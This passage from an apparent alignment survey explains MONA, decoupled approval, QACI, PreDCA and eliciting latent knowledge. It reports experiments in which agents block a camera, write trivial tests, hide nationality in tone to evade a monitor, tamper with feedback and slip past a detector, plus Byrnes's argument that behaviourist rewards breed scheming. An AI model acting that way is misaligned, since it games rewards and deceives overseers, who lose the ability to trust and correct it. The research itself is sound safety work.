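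Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, his name for an innate drive that he thinks makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. If he is right, present approval can guide a mind that can also plan far ahead. He hopes that something similar could work in AI systems that learn as brains do, with honesty as part of a broader set of traits that includes loyalty and obedience. He says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

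One objection in the discussion was that no feedback corrects imagined approval. If Alex comes to imagine Hugh approving of something harmful, the real Hugh may never have a chance to object. Byrnes notes that Alex is guided by his beliefs about Hugh, whether or not they are true. This is the same worry Demski had about the stand-in. Letting the real Hugh correct Alex's idea of him would help, but Alex could then influence the corrections by influencing Hugh.

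A commenter also questioned whether the example escapes the limit on ability, suggesting that very gifted people may choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because other people can check their work more easily. The commenter could not think of anyone in those last two fields whose main motive was imagined approval. Byrnes replied that he needs only a few people who sometimes act this way, because he can then study how a brain does it. He believes some people stick to their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when those they care about most will despise them for it.

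Another commenter thought Alex might be honest only to protect a long-term relationship, since discovering the trick would turn Hugh against him. The commenter also worried that an AI might seek approval from other AIs instead of from people. Byrnes assumes that Alex admires the right person, so the example doesn't settle this second concern.

### One step at a time

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies a related idea to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards strengthen the earlier actions that led to them, so an agent can learn a long strategy that nobody understands. Under MONA, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

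r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only the overseer's forecast can encourage the early steps.

Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which a camera ends the episode after the first box unless the agent blocks its view, shows how this works. The standard version has a four-by-four grid and allows at most 50 steps. The researchers kept two scores. Leaving aside the small penalty for each step, they are:

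| Behaviour | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera and push in both boxes | 2 | 0 |

The agent never receives the ideal reward, which subtracts a point for each box after the first. The overseer bases its forecasts on the behaviour that scores best under that reward. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and it wastes steps for an agent that intends to deliver only one box, so an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to do it. An ordinary agent has a reason to block the camera because it considers the second box it can push in later.

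Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the forecasts. Agents with poorer forecasts had to look further ahead to do the task, but even with large errors they did it well at some horizon without blocking the camera. Agents with no forecasts also needed a longer horizon, though they blocked the camera less than agents with very poor forecasts. When the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera's view, longer horizons remained safe because blocking it took more steps.

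MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering that it could block the camera. To check this, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training stopped it from doing so in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

### Tests and loan applications

Two other experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct but not how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training led the model to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held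 back.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

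Ordinary training produced a higher average than that, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, in a more negative tone than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4 with or without the swap. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still led it to hide the information in the tone, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding.

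In both experiments the two kinds of training used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards could strengthen earlier steps. But the tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

### Where the forecast comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether an action seems useful without seeing its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The hidden signals returned, because the frozen copy also responded to tone and summaries that exploited tone scored well.

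An overseer could ask for help with the forecasts, but the helpers might cause the same problem. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score without mentioning the trick. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. At the extreme, an overseer who lets every plan run and rates it by its result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

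For the learned approval in the camera gridworld, Heath used the difference between the estimates of two trained classifiers, one for the intended behaviour and one for camera-blocking. Heath warns that the absence of camera-blocking in those runs may be weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of the results also come from single runs.

Even with good forecasts, MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval of its current action. The agent could also accidentally reach a position where cheating takes a single step. They therefore could not prove that MONA rules out any class of long strategies, though they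 consider discovering one by accident much less dangerous than deliberately searching for one.

### Asking about a different action

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still tamper if one action is enough to corrupt its rating. The woman could prevent this by rating every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for her each time. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets her give ratings later. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks her to rate the other, called the query, and learns only from that rating.

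Suppose she would give fetching an apricot 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating the machine receives next.

| What the machine does | Rating received for fetching | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent asks for approval of the action it has just taken, so it compares a 1 for fetching with a 10 for tampering and learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, fetching scores one point higher than tampering in both rows, and the extra 10 points don't affect the comparison.

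In symbols, the agent receives δ(s, k) + c for a query k in state s, where δ is her true rating and c is the amount that tampering adds. In one version of the method, learning changes the policy π in proportion to this rating, in the direction ∇ log π(k | s) that makes k more likely. Because the action taken and the query are independent, the average change is

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

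The last factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. On average, the agent therefore learns as it would from honest ratings.

This guarantee requires her ratings to be accurate, including about long-term consequences. It also requires tampering to add the same amount to the rating of every query, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 10 points only to the ratings of queries about tampering. If the machine tampers with probability p, its average rating for tampering is 10p, which exceeds the 1 point for fetching once p is above 10%. A machine that tampers less often than that would still learn to stop, but one that tampers more often would learn to do it more.

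Manipulating the woman would probably break the assumption. Putting her in a good mood might raise all her ratings equally, but convincing her that bruises indicate quality would raise only some of them.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, where the agent's feedback depends on the positions of movable blocks. The agent collected small apples worth 1 point and could open a door to a large one worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

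| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with one-step approval. Without decoupling, the one-step agent collected apples as intended until it happened to pass a block, and then threw it. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that could gain nothing from tampering. In a Q-learning version, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

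The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### What the methods give up

In that experiment, decoupled approval produced about 7% less return than secure rewards. This figure doesn't include losses from human ignorance, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. People may also find it harder to rate actions the agent did not take, since they have to imagine the results.

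The larger loss is good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have predicted a poor result from it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

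The agent can still do better than the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the forecasts correctly predict how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. It can choose each action better than the expert would, but it cannot plan on using its own skill in later steps. If the forecasts instead perfectly predict the results of the best possible play after each action, the agent earns as much observed reward as possible.

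Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by the systems of 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems. They thought it would be more useful where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures, or where AI systems had become too capable for people to evaluate. MONA would also reduce performance the most there, because more of the best strategies would be ones people could not foresee.

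Christiano's answer was to improve the evaluator. He accepted that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, but thought it was enough for a user's abilities to be not too far below the AI's. She could spend days checking a decision the AI made in seconds, get help from other act-based agents, or delegate the checking to people she trusts. If the apricot machine discovered a better way to preserve fruit, it would have to wait to use it until she or one of her helpers understood the chemistry well enough to approve.

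## Locating the person in a model of the physical world

An approval-directed machine has to predict how a particular person would rate its plans, and a machine in an assistance game has to learn what that person prefers. The person is easy to identify in the mathematics, where they have their own symbol and list of actions. In the physical world, the person is a body made of the same kinds of particles as a table, and the machine has to work out which part of the world its goal refers to.

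Demski and Garrabrant ask how an AI could learn the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" (an ontology is a way of dividing the world into things). The AI first has to identify the thing whose goals it is trying to learn. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent that is part of the world has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, and that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent. They were writing about artificial agents, but both points apply to the woman.

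Three proposals would have the AI find the person among the causes of its data. Paul Christiano's version of indirect normativity starts from recordings of a person. Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal devised the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which starts from a file that the person reads and answers. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, proposed PreDCA, which starts from a general definition of an agent.

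| | Indirect normativity | QACI | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers supply | Records of a person's behaviour | A unique file and a day to answer it | A definition of agents and their goals |
| Who the person is | The simplest model that fits the records | Whoever answers the file | A human who could have prevented the AI from running |
| What comes out | A number for the AI to raise | A score for each action the AI could take | A utility function |
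| Computing power the definition assumes | Enough to compare all models and run a very long deliberation | Enough to simulate every computable universe | Enough to check every hypothesis, program and utility function |

No real computer could finish any of these calculations. The definitions specify a goal just as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π" specifies a digit nobody has worked out, so the AI has to make the best estimate it can.

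### Indirect normativity

Under indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, designers describe a process that would work out what is good instead of listing the answers themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a one-line version, in which the value of a world is how good the writer would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise. In outline:

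1. Designers record what a person perceives and how she responds.
2. The definition selects the simplest model that reproduces the records.
3. It places this model of her in an imaginary setting with a very powerful computer and lets her deliberate.
4. She eventually returns a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The number she gives can depend on the AI's actions because, with enough computing power, she could work out what would happen in the real world and score it. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as a person could predict much of her verdict without simulating her, since people can already reason about what such a process would conclude. The AI could also watch people or ask them.

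One critic thought a brain was too delicate to specify in this way, because a small error could turn the model into nonsense. Christiano replied that a nonsensical model would also predict the records badly, which makes it easy to rule out. This reply is convincing for situations like those in the records. But the definition then uses the model in a setting unlike any the woman has known, where two models that agree on every record may behave differently.

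Another reader worried that the AI could influence the imaginary woman to return an easy goal, for example if she simulated the AI on her computer. One suggested remedy was that the process take no input from the AI and return its result blindly. She would still have to avoid running anything like the AI until she knew how to do so safely, so the proposal relies on her judgement as well as her values.

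Christiano presented the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. He later argued for using a rough description of a person only to point the AI towards instructions such as "ask people", an idea close to his work on approval.

### The question-answer counterfactual interval

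Leake's proposal replaces the recordings with one day in a real woman's life. A simple program generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to her computer. She has a day to think and sends back another file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after she has sent it. The AI's goal depends on what she would have answered if the question file had contained something else.

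The original question is meaningless and serves to mark a place and time. Two unrelated files of 1,000 random bits have about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of being identical, so matching files almost certainly come from the same source. The AI can then imagine the woman receiving a different question, such as "What utility function represents human values?", and put her imagined answer into the next imagined question. The chain continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase, followed by a goal in formal mathematics. Each imagined day starts with the woman as she was on the real morning, so she knows nothing of the previous imagined days except what the file tells her.

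Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, describe how to find the file in a model of physics. They consider pairs of programs, f and g. The first splits a complete state of the world w into the file b and everything else, τ, and the second puts them back together:

f(w) = (b, τ) and g(b, τ) = w.

Replacing b with another file b′ of the same length gives an altered world, g(b′, τ). The definition involves following that world forward in time and looking for an answer.

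Many pairs of programs would meet these conditions without finding the woman's computer. For instance, f could contain its own copy of b and "find" it in any world. The definition therefore gives more weight to short, fast programs and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. A program containing a copy of a long random file would be at least about as long as the file, so it would get very little weight.

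Leake and Persson add further safeguards. Two large bodies of data, one created before the question and one after it, help locate the right period of history. The definition selects the states closest in time among those in which the programs work, so that someone who later copies the file cannot easily redirect the definition. The answer must also carry a signature that is too hard for the AI to compute. Designers might generate it with a quantum computer and give the AI only an ordinary one.

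The definition interprets each answer as mathematics that gives a score to every action on a finite list. It combines the scores from all the possible locations, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI chooses a single action. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, says that programs which extract the file from one world would return garbage in the vast majority of others. The hope is that the correct cases will outweigh this noise. The errors might well cancel out if they are random, but not if they all favour the same action.

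Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they specified the signature function mainly by the properties it should have and left open whether to average the scores or use a bargaining rule. The plan also needs an AI that pursues the goal in the formula, which the formula cannot guarantee.

### Precursors and their goals

In PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI would search its model of the universe for the people who made its existence possible, so the method needs no special file.

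The search relies on the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Agents in this theory have hypotheses about physical states and about computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. For example, if a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the universe is running that program.

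An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have acted so that the AI never ran. The woman qualifies if she could have refused to switch it on. The AI then classifies the precursors based on their intelligence, their computing resources and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. It discards any hypothesis about the universe that contains a suspicious precursor, such as someone simulating the world, and excludes animals and earlier AIs. Finally, it infers what the human precursors want and acts on some combination of their goals.

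To infer a goal, the AI gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)].

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The denominator is the probability that a randomly drawn policy π would score at least as high on U as the person's actual policy G. A utility function therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and few random policies would score as high on it as G does.

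Suppose the woman chooses between an apricot and a plum on 20 days, and takes the plum only on day 7. If the random policies toss a coin each day, and the descriptions have the lengths shown, the weights are:

| What she might want | Bits | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricots | 10 | 21 in 1,048,576 | 49 |
| Apricots, but a plum on day 7 | 18 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 4 |
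| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | 1 | All | 0.5 |
| Plums | 10 | All but one | 0.001 |

The AI would conclude that she wants apricots and that the plum was a lapse. The formula also avoids the reversed explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann found, in which a person always aims at the opposite of what she wants. It does so by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann said an AI would need a normative assumption of this kind.

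Regular mistakes are harder to handle. If she took a plum every Sunday for a year, adding "except on Sundays" to the description of her goal would take a few extra bits once and improve the fit every week. With policies drawn by coin toss, the AI would conclude that she wants plums on Sundays. That may be right, or she may have a bad habit she would like to break. One argument for PreDCA is that a person's values are simpler than the biases that distort them, but some biases are simple too. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) lists how to determine what a system values from its physical or computational structure as a philosophical problem in its own right. Kosoy's formula is one proposed answer.

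Readers also asked whether the shortcuts a real AI would need for its search might themselves develop goals. Kosoy replied that the AI would use a learning algorithm whose convergence on the correct hypothesis is proven, or at least a well-supported conjecture. She left the exact assumptions to future work. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and still calls it a hypothesised protocol. A later addition to the overview mentions new publications and several active lines of research, but also more open problems than researchers to work on them.

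### Agents as systems that adapt

PreDCA's measure of agency depends on how well a program achieves some goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead defines an agent causally, roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It does not adapt to the new wiring, whereas the woman would press her button differently if someone rewired it so that each press brought a plum and told her so.

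Kenton and colleagues represent this with two sorts of variables. Some stand for events, such as the press and the arrival of fruit, and others, called mechanisms, stand for the rules that determine those events. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in the mechanisms of its effects. To see what the agent values for its own sake, they remove an effect's further consequences and check whether the agent still adapts to changes in how that effect comes about. If the woman presses the button only to get fruit, she will lose interest in its signal once the signal no longer leads to fruit. In principle, the test can distinguish a goal about the signal from a goal about the apricot.

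This method has several gaps as a way of finding a person. It finds agents in general, so it would also pick out the woman's cat, and it might pick out her employer or a capable AI. Somebody also has to choose the variables first, and a model that describes the kitchen only as particles contains no variable called "press". The result can also depend on when the change happens. A visitor from France who looks the wrong way before crossing a London street fails to adapt on the first day but may have adapted by the end of the week. Similarly, the thermostat's manufacturer would have wired it differently if told about the air conditioner in advance, so the thermostat and its manufacturer together could count as an agent.

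An AI would also need to know how the person would respond to changes that never happen. It could experiment on her, but that would be a poor way to start serving her. It could instead predict her responses from a model that already includes her.

Levine explains a theorem about how much such responses can reveal. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of two conditions. Treatment A works only for the first and treatment B only for the second. If the doctor switches to A once the chance of the first condition exceeds 40%, she must believe that A, where it applies, works 1.5 times as often as B. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised this reasoning to show that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, an agent that chooses nearly optimally under many such changes reveals an approximate causal model of the parts of the world relevant to its goal.

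The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the goal. Otherwise the observer again can't tell wants from mistakes, because a doctor who wanted patients to stay ill but confused the two treatments could make the same choices as a doctor who wanted them to recover and understood the treatments correctly. Levine still treats the definition of goals and beliefs as an open mathematical question.

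### Impostors and simulated worlds

All three proposals could select the wrong thing even if the real woman is present. In Christiano's version, the records come from cameras and microphones, so the simplest model that reproduces them may include faults in the equipment. If a damaged microphone turned every quiet "no" into silence, the model of her would be silent at those moments too. This is the same problem as in the feedback chain, with the recording as the proximal signal.

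In QACI, the programs might locate a backup of the question file on a server. Changing the backup would not change what the woman read, so the imagined answer would be the one she gave to the random file. That answer probably isn't a valid scoring rule, in which case the definition would ignore it. A well-made forgery is more dangerous, because somebody who simulated a copy of the day could write a valid answer and use it to direct the AI.

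This threat exists even if nobody has built the simulation. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might find it simpler to suppose that someone is simulating its data than to specify all of physics and then its own place in the universe. If the simulation hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, it starts with about 1,000 times the weight. When both hypotheses predict the same observations, no evidence can correct this. The AI could act on the simulation hypothesis even if it were false, and the real woman would suffer the results. The threat therefore matters even if people in an adversary's simulation would be helpless anyway, as one reader of a summary of PreDCA argued.

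Leake and Persson's safeguards make an impostor's file harder to use, but they depend on cryptographic assumptions about an AI that may be much more capable than its designers. PreDCA rejects hypotheses with suspicious precursors, which requires a classifier that can recognise them. Kosoy listed the feasibility of this classifier among her main concerns and had no concrete plan for building it.

She has also suggested that PreDCA may not need the filter. She conjectures that an AI and a user who share a world, can each see what the other sees and start with compatible beliefs will reach compatible conclusions. The AI would then accept a simulation hypothesis only if the user ought to accept it too. She has argued that a false world would have to include the user's responses to the AI, so the impostor could not be causally closer to the AI than the user is. However, a simulation might contain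 only a copy of the user that is too crude to count as an agent. Kosoy considered this a more serious problem and thought the theory might need a definition of a coarse-grained agent.

Exact copies of the woman raise a different difficulty. Because they share a history, they want the same things at first, so it hardly matters which one supplies the values. But each copy wants the apricot on her own plate, and they will want different things as their lives diverge.

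### Several candidates and unclear boundaries

Many people could have prevented an AI from existing, including its programmers, the woman's parents and many of her ancestors. PreDCA could combine their goals, but the result would depend on how it compared the strength of one person's wishes with another's. Kosoy therefore suggested that the AI look for the user in particular. The AI would imagine one agent acting at random and calculate how much information about those actions would reach another agent's observations, and how soon. The user would be the precursor whose actions and observations are most closely connected with the AI's.

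Causal closeness to the AI is an imperfect guide to whose wishes should count. The engineer who types the first commands may work for someone else, and an earlier AI that relays those commands is even closer than the engineer. The classifier has to exclude the earlier AI, but no causal measurement can establish that the engineer's employer should have the final say.

It is also unclear which physical system counts as the woman. The universe contains the computation in her brain, but also those in part of her brain, in her brain together with her notebook, and in her household. Several of these could score well as agents with slightly different goals. One may be simpler to describe than the others, but the simplest agent need not be the person the designers had in mind. For example, if she keeps her long-term plans in the notebook, a search that covers only her brain will miss them.

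QACI largely avoids the need to define the boundary of her body. Its answer comes from whatever happens between the question and the reply, including her notes, her computer and anyone she calls. Designers can control some of this by preparing the room and choosing the people, and Leake suggested using several participants who could work together. But an alarming question might lead her to do things the designers hadn't prepared for, and anyone who reached her that day could affect the answer.

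### A person altered after the AI starts

If the AI, once running, persuades the woman to want an empty plate, its target stays the same under all three definitions. PreDCA's definition of a precursor excludes anyone whose existence depends on what the AI does, so Kosoy concluded that it would detect only the people who existed before any modification. In QACI, as with the note in the imaginary envelope, changing the woman today cannot affect what she would have answered on a past day.

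The AI still has to learn about the past from present evidence. A reader asked what would happen if somebody destroyed or faked that evidence, and the reply was that physical events leave so many traces that a sufficiently capable AI could reconstruct the events. The reader agreed that traces would remain but asked whether anyone could prove there would be enough. The AI has no reason to destroy the traces, but it could do so by accident, and people could do so deliberately.

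Fixing the target in the past also limits later corrections, as it does with counterfactual rewards. PreDCA may handle the apricot allergy better, because the woman already wanted to stay healthy and the AI can apply that wish to the new fact. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the plan depends entirely on one mathematical formalisation. According to the critique, Kosoy expects some permanent commitment to be unavoidable and is looking for the best one. She acknowledged that once the AI was confident it had identified the right people, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred goals required. She thought better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

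QACI leaves more of this choice to the woman in the room. Leake considered it desirable for the AI to be unable to change the values behind its goal, but the woman's answer could be a rule requiring the AI to follow her later instructions. That would let her change her mind, but also give the AI a reason to influence those instructions.

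## Reading the distal state out of the AI's own model

An AI that could find the woman in its model of the physical world would probably represent the apricot there too, along with any wax copy. Its designers might therefore define its goal in terms of what the AI already represents, instead of a camera image or a button press. Hibbard's model-based utility functions rely on this idea, but the designers still have to find the part of the model that represents the intended target. They could try training the AI to answer questions about what it knows. The Alignment Research Center calls the problem of how to do this eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

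### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. It works as follows:

1. A learned predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
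3. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video will get a good judgement, and carries them out.

Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would look fine, so the search could select those actions. But to predict this video, the predictor has to account for the picture somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

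People can reliably train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms. The other, the human simulator, answers with its prediction of what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
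|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief clumsily covers the lens and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves no sign that a person could notice | No | No | Yes |

If the AI chose its actions using the human simulator's answers, it would again gain by fooling people.

Errors in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it can reproduce them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an evaluator's mistakes as learnable if, somewhere in training, the AI's best guess about her answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the diamond is gone but 90% sure that she will say it is there. If it scores a point for matching her answer, saying "there" earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for "gone".

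### Two strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for one plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They consider the worst case because they want a method that keeps working however capable the AI becomes.

One strategy is to get the answers from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the vault's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. The observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A direct translator would match the operator's label, but a reporter that imitates the observer would not.

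The breaker replies with a reporter that uses human concepts but applies them more thoroughly than any human. It checks all 100 weaknesses, so its answers also match the operator's labels. It fails only when the AI uses something outside human understanding, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The training data contain no labelled examples of such an attack, because people devised all the attacks in them.

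Another strategy penalises reporters for relying on late steps in the predictor's calculation. Because the theft comes before the video in the feedback chain, the predictor may compute it first. A direct translator could then answer before the video is computed, but a human simulator needs the images. If the theft appears at step 60 and the full video at step 100, the penalty favours the direct translator.

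In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera at step 40 and later steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the tampering. By step 40, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that answers "there" as soon as it can determine either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can stop 20 steps before the direct translator. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty may select for it.

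These cases show that the strategies can fail, not that they usually would. At the time, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. The direct translator may also be very complicated if the AI's concepts differ greatly from ours.

An AI's honest answers to plain questions might be enough to define a goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could use the answers to check what will happen to her over the next 24 hours, and choose which possible future version of herself to trust with later decisions. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and so on. The AI would only have to answer whether the person shown in a video is really alive, well and free from interference, never whether a future is good.

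### Experiments with mistaken supervisors

Language models sometimes fail to report what they know. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models and found that they often let a false statement pass in a routine task, although they had detected the error and reliably corrected it when asked about it directly.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out such knowledge without any human answers. Their method gives the model unlabelled statements and searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score

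U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked true, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and revises them as it adds more. The researchers then train the model on the result.

In one test, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time, and the method was right 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the correct answers. The method also matched training on correct answers in tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions. This is good evidence that a model can contain information its supervisors lack, and that researchers can extract it.

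But the method finds whichever concept makes the labels fit together best, and since the formula doesn't refer to truth, that concept might be "what people would believe" instead. In the blog test, the human answers were often wrong but perfectly consistent. The method also needs a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

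Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for cases where another feature stands out more than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of the methods they tested more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

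Neither training on easier questions with known answers nor combining several methods reliably solved the problem. The model was small, so the results may not carry over to the best current systems. But they show that success on ordinary tests is weak evidence that a method has found the truth, because those tests rarely contain a strong alternative that the method could find instead.

Another approach is to tell the model how unreliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all.

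| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Only six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to use them. The task was also easier than the diamond case, because honesty already received the most reward whenever s was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen rewarded, while the reporter in the diamond case would have to be honest when no human has ever known the answer.

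Researchers have also tested extraction methods on secrets they planted. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that people can sometimes guess such a word from the hints. It adds a model with a less obvious secret, the user's gender, which the model uses to tailor its answers but denies knowing.

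### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

If developers can read what an AI believes, they could also reward or penalise it for those beliefs. Almost all rewards in current use depend only on an AI's outward behaviour and its results. Byrnes calls such rewards behaviourist, and argued in 2025 that they would eventually produce an AI that schemes, meaning one that appears cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave.

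Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. If overseers catch nine lies in ten, the rule "don't lie" predicts the rewards fairly well, but "don't get caught lying" predicts them perfectly. The penalty depends on the lie only through detection, just as the label depended on the strawberry only through the button press. He thinks setting traps for the AI would not change this. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns which escapes fail, and still leaves if he finds the gate open and the guards gone.

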